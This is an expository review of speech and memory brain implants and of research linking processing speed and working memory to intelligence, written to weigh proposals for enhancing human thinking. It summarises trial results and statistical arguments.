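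Applying the other laboratory results to her in the same way would be risky. The participants knew that their puzzle had an answer and that somebody expected them to find it within the session. She doesn't know whether her conjecture is true, or whether she should work on something else. Over two years she also learns new mathematics and talks to colleagues, so by the time she finds the proof she knows things she didn't know when she started. A twenty-minute break in a laboratory may have little in common with setting a problem aside for a summer.

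If Simon is right that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving, her work consists of the same kinds of steps as the puzzles, only many more of them. That is plausible, but experiments of this length can't test it, because they can only use problems that a fair number of people solve in the time available. Suppose a good mathematician has a 1 in 4,000 chance of coming up with a particular idea in any given hour of work. If an experimenter gave 100 such mathematicians an hour each on a problem that requires the idea, there would be about a 2.5 per cent chance that even one of them would solve it. The experimenter would probably drop the problem as too hard. If the mathematicians had worked ten times faster, the chance would still have been only about 22 per cent.

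## Brain implants: clinical trials and proposals for enhancement

Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of paralysed people so that a computer can turn their attempts to speak or move into text. This is the closest anyone has come to writing without using their hands or voice, so the trials help to show whether people form thoughts faster than they can speak or write them. In other trials, researchers have stimulated the brain to try to improve memory. All the participants had paralysis, epilepsy or a brain injury, and none of the trials tested whether an implant made anyone better at reasoning.

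### How a speech implant works

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe an implant in a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. It turns his attempts to speak into text in four steps:

1. Four small grids, with 256 electrodes between them, sit in the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech.
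2. When he tries to speak, the electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons. A computer measures two features of the signal at each electrode, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the latest numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English and for silence.
4. A language model combines these probabilities with statistics about which words tend to follow one another, and picks the likeliest sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

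The words appear on a screen, and the system can read them aloud in a voice resembling the one he had before his illness.

The language model matters because the third step makes many mistakes. In an earlier trial, reported in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023), the network got about 20 per cent of speech sounds wrong, mostly by confusing sounds that people make in similar ways, such as "b" and "p". If the network can't tell "bat" from "pat", the language model can still choose "bat" when the previous word is "cricket".

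To train the network, researchers show the participant a sentence and record brain activity while the participant tries to say it. Willett and colleagues collected 10,850 sentences from one woman with ALS. They also put electrodes in part of Broca's area, which scientists had long linked to higher-level speech planning, but found almost no usable information there. The usable signals were commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat.

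### From 18 words per minute to 78

Early users of such implants typed up to about 40 characters per minute by moving a cursor to one letter at a time. In 2021, a man with a spinal cord injury instead imagined writing with a pen. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, he wrote 90 characters, or 18 words, per minute. The decoder got 94 per cent of characters right, and over 99 per cent with autocorrection.

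Implants that decode speech are much faster. The woman in Willett and colleagues' 2023 trial averaged 62 words per minute, but the decoder got 23.8 per cent of her words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 9.1 per cent wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. Another team reached 78 words per minute that year with a 1,024-word vocabulary, a record according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

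Accuracy then improved quickly. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), the first report on the man with 256 electrodes, gave a sustained accuracy of 97.5 per cent with the large vocabulary. By 2026, his accuracy was 99.2 per cent when he copied sentences from a screen.

In everyday use at home over 19 months, he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. The decoder got 53.3 per cent of them completely right, he corrected another 12.9 per cent, and he rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. He judged strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and he often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect result less likely.

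Neuralink announced its first detailed speech results on 28 October 2026. According to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 5.8 per cent of words wrong. The company plans to enrol about six people, and the trial's main purpose is to measure harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months. 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) points out that Neuralink did not say whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was copying prompted text. Both make a large difference, as the gap between copying and everyday use in Card and colleagues' trial shows.

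| Year | What the participant attempts | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Share of conversational speed (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Handwriting | Any | 18 | 11% |
| 2023 | Speech | 125,000 | 62 | 39% |
| 2023 | Speech | 1,024 | 78 | 49% |
| 2026 | Typing with ten fingers | Any | 22 | 14% |
| 2026 | Speech, in daily life | 125,000 | 56 | 35% |
| 2026 | Speech, Neuralink | 125,000 | 75 | 47% |

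A man with a spinal cord injury typed by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that his speed rose from 30–40 characters per minute to 110. The decoder's design stayed the same throughout, so he seems to have improved by practising, as people do on a real keyboard.

No implant has reached half the speed of ordinary conversation. The man who averaged 56 words per minute at home was about as fast as the average volunteer using a keyboard, who typed 51. At one bit per letter, his rate is 4.7 bits per second, about half that of the fast typist in Zheng and Meister's calculation.

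This was still a large gain for him. His best alternatives had been a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3 words per minute, and people trained to interpret his speech, at 6.8. With the implant he talked to his family and friends and kept a full-time job. His case supports one prediction of the enhancement view, because he had plenty to say and a faster channel let him say it. But the implant only brought him back to about a third of normal speaking speed. The trial is no evidence that somebody who can already talk at 160 words per minute also has much more to say than speech allows.

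The system was on for 3,801 hours. At 56 words per minute, his 1.96 million words would take about 583 of those hours, or 15 per cent. He spent much of the remaining time controlling his computer with a cursor and presumably listening to other people, and the system was idle for some of it. A decoder ten times faster could have shortened only the 583 hours spent producing words.

### Reading words that nobody tries to say

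Trying to speak tires people with ALS, so researchers have also tried to decode words that a person only imagines. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues worked with four people who already had electrodes in the motor cortex. Imagining a word produced much the same pattern of firing as trying to say it, but weaker.

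Three of the participants imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a computer decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the computer got 14, 24 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of the three also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26 and 54 per cent. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* reports even wider variation in another brain region. A decoder choosing among eight imagined words was right 79 per cent of the time for one person and 23 per cent for the other, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

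Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid without being told to count in words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. When participants thought about open prompts, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish these phrases because they couldn't be sure the words reflected what the participants had been thinking.

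The counting experiment shows that some private speech reaches the motor cortex, where a speech implant can detect it. Kunz and colleagues therefore tested a lock that the user opens by imagining a keyword. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay on neural interfaces, compares speech implants to mending a broken wire between intention and action, and concludes that private thoughts in other regions remain untouched. The comparison is mostly right, with the private speech that reaches the motor cortex as an exception.

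Strasser argues more generally that implants will not read thoughts people have no other way to express. A decoder learns from examples of brain activity labelled with what the person was thinking. The word "cat" is easy to label, and so is middle C, which a person can hum. The exact sound of an imagined orchestra is much harder, because the musician can't reproduce it well enough to give the computer the right answer, and the imagined sound drifts from one attempt to the next. If a thought can be labelled, the person can usually express it already without an implant, so Strasser asks why a healthy person would not just do that.

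This is slightly too strong, because the label can come from the researchers. One participant in the inner speech study could communicate only by moving the eyes, but the experimenters knew which word they had asked for, and imagined words could still be told apart in the recordings. The argument works better if it claims only that somebody has to know what the person was thinking. If the mathematician has a vague sense that two lemmas belong together, nobody, including her, can supply the label at the time. She might supply it a week later, after turning the hunch into a proposition, but by then she would have done most of the work.

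### What more electrodes would add

Jiang argues that adding electrodes increases the three quantities people call bandwidth at different rates. The signal that a device records grows almost without limit. The amount a computer can decode from it grows more slowly. The rate at which a person expresses what she means grows a little and then levels off, because she still has to form each thought, choose it over the alternatives and confirm it.

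Willett and colleagues' data fit the early part of this account. Each time they doubled the number of electrodes in their analysis, the share of wrong words fell to 0.57 of its previous value. If that trend continued, 16 times as many electrodes would cut the error rate from 23.8 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The woman would spend less time on corrections, but the decoder follows her attempts to speak, so it can't produce words faster than she attempts them. Between 2023 and 2026, accuracy with the large vocabulary rose from 76 to 99 per cent, while speeds went from 62 words per minute to between 56 and 75. Different people took part, and illness limits how fast each of them can attempt to speak, so the comparison is only suggestive.

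Checking what the implant has decoded may also limit how fast a person can write. Suppose a future implant predicts whole sentences before the mathematician has finished thinking of them. If she has to read each one before sending it, she can't write faster than she reads, and people read at most a few times as fast as an advanced typist types. She could skip the check, but then she would sometimes send things she didn't mean.

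Jiang also suggests an evolutionary reason for the levelling off. As mammalian brains evolved, they grew several thousandfold but their rhythms kept similar frequencies, perhaps because the muscles they control work at much the same speed in every species. A stream of intentions that ran a thousand times faster than the body would need a brain with very different timing. This makes a hidden fast stream less plausible, but the argument rests on what brains evolved to do, and nobody has measured the stream itself.

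Devices that write to the brain face a similar problem. According to Jiang, copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else's brain would not make that person a pianist, because the pattern fits the pianist's own hands and years of corrected mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts, which is what matters for a mathematician. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with Bostrom that the eyes already take in information well, and adds that an implant could do better only by linking new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills. Scientists are far from working out the "data format" in which the brain stores those beliefs and skills.

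### Stimulating the brain to improve memory

Trials of memory implants have tested ways to help patients remember pictures or words they are looking at, not ways to write facts into memory. Most participants have severe epilepsy and already have electrodes in their brains for a few days or weeks so that doctors can find where their seizures start.

The best-known work is by Robert Hampson and colleagues, who stimulate the hippocampus, a structure that forms new memories. They first record its activity while a patient does a memory task, then build a model that predicts how one group of neurons responds to another when the patient remembers successfully. On a later day, they deliver pulses in the pattern the model predicts. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that their first human trial, in 2018, had eight patients and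 improved memory by about 35 per cent, but considers it unproven that the result generalizes.

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 25 of the group's patients. Each patient saw a picture, touched it, and after a short delay picked it out from several others. At least 15 minutes later, the patient rated how familiar that picture looked beside two others. Stimulation began when the picture first appeared and lasted four seconds. On some trials, the pulses followed a random pattern or one meant for a different kind of picture.

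| History of head injury | Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated mild to moderate | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The matching pattern raised scores by about ten percentage points in every group, while the other patterns mostly had no effect or made memory worse. This is good evidence that the benefit depends on the pattern and not just on receiving electrical stimulation. The researchers concluded that people with brain injuries benefited more than the others, but these combined scores don't show that. They left out pictures of buildings because they thought the category was badly defined. One of the two stimulation methods always made performance worse on those pictures, so including them would have reduced the average gain.

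*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial of fixed stimulation patterns for specific content, such as animals or tools, in 14 patients. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered losses by almost two to one. Nearly all the improvements were in patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The researchers describe the accuracy of their patterns as low.

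Other groups stimulate the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, only when a computer detects that the patient is about to fail to store a word. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018) reports that this improved later recall. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* (2023) found that, in 47 patients, it worked specifically at sites near the long fibres that connect brain regions. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, which covers results from an American military research programme, reports that stimulation helped when the brain was storing words poorly but did harm when it was storing them well.

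That last result counts against using the same method to give a healthy person a superhuman memory. It suggests that stimulation helps when memory lapses, so someone who has few lapses would gain little and could do worse. Nobody knows what the stimulation would do in a healthy brain, because surgeons don't implant electrodes in healthy people.

The trial that came closest to testing thinking more broadly involved five people with moderate to severe brain injuries. Surgeons implanted electrodes in the thalamus, which helps keep the rest of the brain alert. The participants' executive attention improved, and *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (2026) reports that all five also recalled more memories from their own lives. The trial shows that stimulation can restore some general mental abilities after an injury, but not whether it can raise them above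 the normal level.

### Implants that would change thinking itself

mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, puts the case against wider channels by comparing people with bonobos. Both species have similar eyes, ears and hands, so information enters and leaves their brains at roughly similar rates, and the large differences are in how the brain is built. In mdserruya's words, "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." The comparison is not entirely clean, because people can speak and bonobos can't, which is a big difference in output. But a bonobo with a speech implant would still have little to say, so the conclusion survives. What enhancement needs, on this view, is extra brain circuitry that develops alongside the person's own.

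Companies are still pursuing enhancement. Paradromics (2026) describes its implant as a platform to "restore and enhance human capabilities", although its first user is a woman with motor neuron disease who used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The more ambitious ideas come mostly from essays and forum posts. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021) lists several, including quick lookup of facts, a working memory that holds about four more items, and sending someone a mental model without having to explain it. niplav also objects that most proposals for "merging" people with AI only speed up what a person could do at a keyboard.

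That objection applies to quick lookup but not to a larger working memory or to an implant that lets different parts of the brain exchange more information. Either might help the mathematician form ideas, which faster text entry does not do, and Amdahl's limit would then no longer constrain her. There are three proposals for achieving this, but none has a working device.

**Sharing thoughts.** *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes connecting people's brains through a translator. The system would first learn how each brain responds to sights, sounds and touch. It would then learn to predict what the person will say or write a few seconds later, which would provide the labels that Strasser says are missing. Finally, two people would talk for months while also sending brain activity through the translator, and use speech to correct misunderstandings. This is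 an answer to Bostrom's objection that each brain represents concepts in its own way.

The author expects two linked people to communicate better than by speech after about four months, and bets that a mathematician's help could cut the time needed to understand most of modern algebraic topology from a year to a week. Both estimates assume electrodes with about a million times the resolution of today's 256 channels. With such hardware, the author gives the method a roughly 55 per cent chance of working at all, and gives ten linked people about a 30 per cent chance of being able to carry out a "pivotal act", one that averts a looming catastrophe. The author also estimates a 75 per cent chance of avoiding acute hallucinations and psychosis and, if that succeeds, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a slower, chronic form. Together, these two estimates imply a 40 per cent chance of one or the other.

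The evidence for the prediction step is thin. A commenter pointed out that in the study cited for it, a decoder only had to pick which of ten short phrases a participant had been told to say, and it was right 68 per cent of the time. The author admitted having misread the study but still expected better electrodes to make the prediction possible. The nearest real experiment was in rats. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013) describes how researchers took stimulation patterns from trained rats and delivered them to untrained ones, which then did better on a memory task. The patterns helped the untrained rats retain information over a delay, which is much simpler than passing on a theorem.

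**Adding connections within one brain.** In the 2022 essay on prosthetic connectivity, tsvibt proposes wiring together distant parts of the same brain. One set of electrodes would detect neurons firing, and another would excite neurons elsewhere. Long-range fibres make up more than half of the cerebrum, which suggests that lack of space limited how many could evolve. A wire might carry the same signal in less space. One version would send signals from areas involved in abstract thought to the visual cortex, so that the person could use its powerful pattern recognition on their own thinking. Another would record the brain activity behind a thought and replay it later, to recover more of the thought than notes can.

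The brain would learn to use the new connections by itself, so nobody would have to decode anything, and the lack of labels would not matter. But tsvibt calls the idea pure speculation and lists many reasons it might fail. More than 200 million fibres already connect the two halves of the brain, so a noticeable improvement might take millions of new connections. Each electrode could damage the tissue around it. Electrodes can excite neurons but may not be able to inhibit them. The brain may also already have all the connections it can use. Redirecting signals to a new region might need only tens of thousands of connections, but that is still far more than the 256 electrodes in the man with ALS.

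**Expanding working memory.** Another LessWrong proposal is based on the theory that brain waves link the parts of a thought. If someone imagines running through a forest with a dog, the neurons for the dog, the running and the trees would fire in time with the same wave. An implant could find groups of neurons that share a wave, store their firing pattern and replay it before the thought faded. It could do this without decoding what the pattern meant, so it too would avoid the problem of labels.

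While writing the proposal, the author found a limit. Telling many waves apart takes time, and by the author's calculation a brain could distinguish only about six items in a tenth of a second. Reading out 40 items, about ten times the usual number, would take two-thirds of a second. The author concluded that physics rules out a much larger store with immediate access, and instead proposed an implant that would keep old thoughts and replay them when they seemed relevant. Two-thirds of a second is still much faster than leafing through a notebook, so this limit alone would not make the implant useless. A more serious doubt, which the author shares, is whether replaying a pattern would help much if the brain lacked the circuits to control it. The author was about 30 per cent confident that this kind of implant would be extremely productive on its own.

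## Processing speed, working memory and intelligence across people

People differ in processing speed and working memory capacity, so researchers can study how each relates to reasoning even though no implant has increased either. If speed or capacity helps people think, those who have more of it should do better on reasoning tests, and they tend to, although the size of the advantage depends on the measure. It is harder to tell whether speed and capacity cause better reasoning, and a few experiments have tried to find out by changing them.

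### What mental tests have in common

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure such links with a correlation, which is 0 when two scores are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. For example, *On the interplay of temporal resolution power and spatial suppression* reports correlations of 0.51 between reasoning and speed scores, 0.46 between reasoning and memory scores, and 0.39 between speed and memory scores.

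General intelligence, or *g*, is whatever such scores share. Suppose a single common factor explains all three correlations. The correlation between any two tests then equals the product of their separate correlations with the factor. If these are *a* for reasoning, *b* for speed and *c* for memory, then

*a* × *b* = 0.51, *a* × *c* = 0.46, *b* × *c* = 0.39

The solution is *a* = 0.78, *b* = 0.66 and *c* = 0.59. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so *g* accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores, 43 per cent in speed scores and 35 per cent in memory scores.

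This calculation does not explain why the scores correlate. *Binet's Error* describes two main candidate explanations. The first is that people differ in processing speed. On this view, everybody runs much the same mental program on simple tasks, but some people have a faster processor, which helps with everything. The second is that people differ in how well they control their own attention and thoughts. If the first explanation is right, the enhancement view has a strong argument, because a faster brain would also be more intelligent.

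### Reaction time and inspection time

*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports results from 2,196 people in and around Glasgow, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In the simple reaction time task, each person rested a finger on a button and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared on a small screen. In the four-choice task, they rested two fingers of each hand on buttons labelled 1 to 4 and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. The 30-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds on the simple task and 539 on the four-choice task.

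Everybody also took an intelligence test with items such as number series, mental arithmetic and analogies. Faster people tended to score higher. Within the three age groups, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.32 for simple reaction time and between 0.44 and 0.53 for four-choice reaction time. (They are negative in the original, because a shorter time goes with a higher score.) Der and Deary cite an earlier review of 50 years of research that found lower correlations, from 0.22 for simple reaction time to 0.40 for eight-choice reaction time.

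After adjustment for age, the correlation between four-choice reaction time and test scores was 0.49, so reaction time accounts for 0.49 × 0.49 = 24 per cent of the variation in scores. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so somebody who always guesses 100 for a stranger's IQ will typically be wrong by about 15 points. Knowing the stranger's four-choice reaction time would reduce that error to about 13 points.

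Part of this link may come from the test's time limit, as Der and Deary acknowledge. The test allows ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, so people who work quickly get further.

Inspection time is a purer measure of processing speed because people do not have to respond quickly. Two vertical lines of different lengths flash on a screen, a pattern then covers them, and the person takes as long as they like to decide which line was longer. The task is easy if the lines stay up for a second. Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which a person still gets a set share of answers right, usually between 75 and 90 per cent.

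Early studies reported correlations between inspection time and intelligence as high as 0.9, but they had few participants and often included people with very low scores, which inflates a correlation. A meta-analysis of 92 studies by Grudnik and Kranzler, cited in *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?*, found an average of 0.30. The average rose to 0.51 after corrections for measurement error and for samples that covered too narrow a range of ability.

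### How close is working memory to intelligence?

The simplest test of short-term memory is digit span. The examiner reads out digits, such as 7, 2, 9, 4, and the person repeats them in the same order or, in the harder version, in reverse. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the backward version is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as the forward one. Both versions require storing the same digits, but the backward one also requires rearranging them. This is evidence against the idea that better storage alone would make people more intelligent.

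Modern working memory tests require people to store and process information at the same time. In one test, people judge whether a pattern is symmetrical, then see a red square in a particular position. They repeat this up to seven times with different patterns and squares, then recall the positions of the squares in order.

Kyllonen and Christal (1990) compared several working-memory tests with several reasoning tests in four studies, with 2,144 participants in total. They estimated the correlation between the two abilities at 0.80 to 0.90 and called their paper *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?* But reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge, and working memory to processing speed.

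In 2005, Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined the results of many studies and found an average correlation of only 0.48 between working memory and intelligence, a figure that *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* also cites. They concluded that the two are different things. Other psychologists re-analysed the data and found higher correlations, though still below 1.

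Much of the disagreement is about whether to correlate test scores or the abilities behind them. Any single test also measures irrelevant things, such as how good somebody is at remembering squares. Suppose the two abilities correlate at 0.80, but only 60 per cent of the variation in each test reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. The test scores would then correlate at 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Kyllonen and Christal tried to remove the irrelevant part by using only what several tests had in common. Their estimate is probably closer to the true relation between the abilities, but it depends more on the statistical model.

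The last column of the table shows how often, if we pick two people at random, the one who does better on the measure also has the higher intelligence score. With no correlation, this would happen half the time.

| Measure | Correlation with intelligence or reasoning | Variation it accounts for | Better on both, out of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time | 0.22 to 0.30 | 5% to 9% | 57 to 60 |
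| Four-choice reaction time | 0.49 | 24% | 66 |
| Inspection time, as measured | 0.30 | 9% | 60 |
| Inspection time, corrected | 0.51 | 26% | 67 |
| Working memory, average of many studies | 0.48 | 23% | 66 |
| Working memory, shared part of several tests | 0.80 to 0.90 | 64% to 81% | 80 to 86 |

Working memory correlates more strongly with intelligence than processing speed does only if the right thing to compare is what several tests have in common. That result would fit Finley's view that the limited capacity of working memory is the main bottleneck of human thought, but a correlation of 0.85 doesn't prove it, because something else might improve both reasoning and memory scores.

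Several studies tested whether people fail hard problems because they run out of working memory capacity, by checking whether working memory matters most for the problems that require holding the most in mind. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) showed in simulations that the presence or absence of this pattern is weak evidence either way. Capacity limited reasoning in all three of their models, yet almost any pattern could result.

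The psychologist Adam Chuderski found that working memory and reasoning correlated more strongly when people had to hurry (Scientific American, *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*). Perhaps people with a small working memory can make up for it by going through a problem more slowly in smaller pieces. If so, extra time can partly replace extra capacity, which favours faster thinking over a larger working memory.

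### Are fast people really just attentive?

A person whose mind wanders for a moment during an inspection time test will miss two lines that appear for a tenth of a second. In *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) tested whether such lapses of attention explain why inspection time correlates with intelligence. They gave many tests to 293 adults aged 18 to 35. One reasoning task was to find the odd one out among groups of letters such as NOPQ, DEFL, ABCD, HIJK and UVWX (the answer is DEFL, because its letters are not consecutive). In one attention test, a star flashed on one side of the screen and a letter appeared briefly on the other, so people had to resist looking at the star.

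Reasoning correlated at 0.38 with inspection time and at 0.67 with attention control. Once the researchers took attention control and other measures of speed into account, inspection time was no longer significantly related to reasoning. People with slow inspection times also lost more accuracy when they had to watch an empty spot for up to 12 seconds before a letter appeared there. Ordinary reaction time did not predict this loss.

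These results suggest that people can be both fast and intelligent because they concentrate well. But most of the attention tests required quick responses, and attention control correlated at 0.72 with reaction time, so the attention scores may partly measure speed. Tsukahara and colleagues raise this possibility, but they found that attention and inspection time remained closely linked after they adjusted for reaction time. They also stress that their statistical analysis does not establish causation.

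Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) separated raw speed from how efficiently a person picks out what is relevant, both of which affect reaction time. In their model, evidence for each possible answer builds up separately, and the person gives the answer whose evidence reaches a threshold first. Suppose evidence for the right answer grows at 3 units per second and evidence for the wrong one at 1, with some random variation. The average of the two rates, 2, measures raw speed, and the difference, also 2, measures efficiency. Someone with rates of 4 and 2 has a higher raw speed, 3, but the same efficiency.

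They fitted this model to about 1,070 young adults and more than 9,000 children aged nine or ten. The participants watched a series of pictures and decided whether each matched a fixed target or, in a harder version, the picture two places earlier. In the easier version, efficiency accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in general mental ability among adults and 15 per cent among children. In the harder version, it accounted for about 20 per cent in both groups. Raw speed accounted for less than 1 per cent in every case.

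This is a serious problem for the idea that intelligence is a matter of processing speed. But the hard version is itself a working-memory test, so its link with general ability is not surprising. Some researchers also interpret raw speed in this model as urgency or arousal, so it may reflect how much people were hurrying rather than how fast their neurons work.

The model also helps show what a software brain would gain from running ten thousand times faster. Its rates would be 30,000 and 10,000 instead of 3 and 1, and the random variation would grow in proportion. Every race would have the same winner, ten thousand times sooner, so the brain would make the same mistakes. People who are naturally fast on these tasks differ from others in more than speed, so comparing fast and slow people tells us little about speeding up one mind.

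### Speeding people up with nicotine

To find out whether speed causes intelligence, researchers have to change people's speed and see whether their test scores change too. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter*, using nicotine delivered through the skin. The 47 participants took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which one had been given.

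The researchers measured speed with a memory-scanning task, in which people memorised a few digits, then saw a single digit and decided whether it was among them. The researchers timed the responses and recorded the P3, an electrical wave that appears on the scalp roughly a third of a second after a person sees something that needs a decision. With nicotine, people responded faster and the P3 came earlier, but their intelligence scores did not change significantly.

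Schubert and colleagues concluded that the result contradicts theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggest that some structural property of the brain affects both speed and intelligence. *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics* discusses one candidate, the long fibres that carry signals between brain regions. A shared cause like this could produce the correlations in the table. If the quality of the fibres correlated at 0.7 with speed and at 0.7 with intelligence, speed and intelligence would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if neither affected the other.

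When Der and Deary combined their three age groups, the correlation between four-choice reaction time and intelligence rose to 0.58, higher than in any single group. Older people tend to react more slowly and score lower on intelligence tests, so age is a shared cause that makes the two measures appear more closely related.

A shared cause is plausible, but the nicotine experiment is weaker evidence for it than the title suggests. The conference abstract *Faster equals smarter?* estimates that nicotine accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in reaction times, 12 per cent in P3 timing and 5 per cent in intelligence scores. The last figure missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.078), but it is not obviously different from the other two, so the experiment did not show that nicotine had no effect on intelligence scores.

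Even if faster processing does raise intelligence, nicotine should produce only a small gain. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* reports effects of 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations on measures of movement, attention and memory. Suppose nicotine made people 0.3 standard deviations faster, and the whole correlation between speed and intelligence, say 0.5, came from speed causing intelligence. Intelligence scores would then rise by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. If scores from the two sessions correlate at 0.8, an experiment with 47 people would detect a gain that small only about one time in three.

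Nicotine may not affect speed alone either. A University of Copenhagen psychologist told ScienceNordic that it made people answer faster but less accurately. If so, the loss of accuracy could hide a real benefit of speed.

### Training working memory

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people could raise their reasoning scores by training their working memory. Participants watched a square jump between positions on a screen while listening to letters, and had to notice whenever the position or the letter matched the one a certain number of steps earlier. The number of steps went up as they improved. After practicing for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days, they had gained more on a reasoning test than people who had not trained, and those who trained for longer gained more.

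This result attracted much attention because it seemed to show that a larger working memory makes people reason better. However, the comparison group had done nothing in the meantime, so some of the gain may have come from motivation or from being used to concentrating on tests.

Later results were mostly disappointing. *Can we enhance working memory?* combined 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants and found an average effect on reasoning of 0.007 standard deviations, or a tenth of an IQ point. The plausible range was from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 1.8. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a review for sports scientists, reaches an equally negative conclusion based on Sala and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses.

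*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly more positive results. It compares training that makes people constantly update what they hold in mind, as Jaeggi's did, with training that only makes them remember longer lists. Updating training improved performance outside working memory by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.008 for list training, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The outcomes included mathematics and self-control as well as intelligence.

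This evidence shows that working-memory training is a poor way to become more intelligent. Whether a larger working memory would help is less clear, because training hardly enlarges it. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* reports only a small improvement in working memory, and Fu and colleagues found that updating training raised scores on untrained memory-span tests by 0.18 standard deviations. If the whole correlation of 0.48 between working memory and reasoning were causal, such a gain would raise reasoning by 0.18 × 0.48 = 0.09 standard deviations, or 1.3 IQ points, which is within the range that the 33 comparisons allow. If the correlation were 0.80 and entirely causal, the expected gain would be about 2.1 points, slightly outside that range.

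*Can we enhance working memory?* also checked whether studies with larger gains in working memory had larger gains in reasoning, and found no significant relation. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a causal link. For each standard deviation of improvement in working memory, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.31 standard deviations in reasoning to a gain of 0.58, a range that includes a full causal effect of 0.48.

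Both kinds of experiment show that small increases in speed or capacity bring little or no measurable gain in reasoning, as almost everybody should expect. They cannot rule out a large gain from a tenfold increase.

### Why the correlations do not extend to superhuman minds

Even if the correlation between reaction time and intelligence held far beyond the human range, it would predict the IQ of a good student rather than a superintelligence. The 30-year-olds in Der and Deary's sample took an average of 290 milliseconds to press the button, with a standard deviation of 74. Somebody ten thousand times faster would take practically no time, which is 3.9 standard deviations better than average. With a correlation of 0.27, a straight line through the data predicts an intelligence score 3.9 × 0.27, or about 1.1, standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 116.

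The four-choice task gives a different estimate for the same people. Their average reaction time was 539 milliseconds, which is 7.5 standard deviations above zero, and its correlation with intelligence was 0.44. The regression line therefore predicts an IQ of about 149 at a reaction time of zero. That IQ would correspond to a score of 72 on Der and Deary's test, which has a maximum of 65.

A third method assumes that each halving of reaction time, rather than each millisecond saved, adds the same amount to a person's score. Within the range of real people, this curve is almost indistinguishable from the straight line. But a ten-thousandfold speed-up is more than 13 halvings, so the method predicts an IQ above 500. We cannot use the data to choose between these methods, because nobody in the sample was even ten times faster than average.

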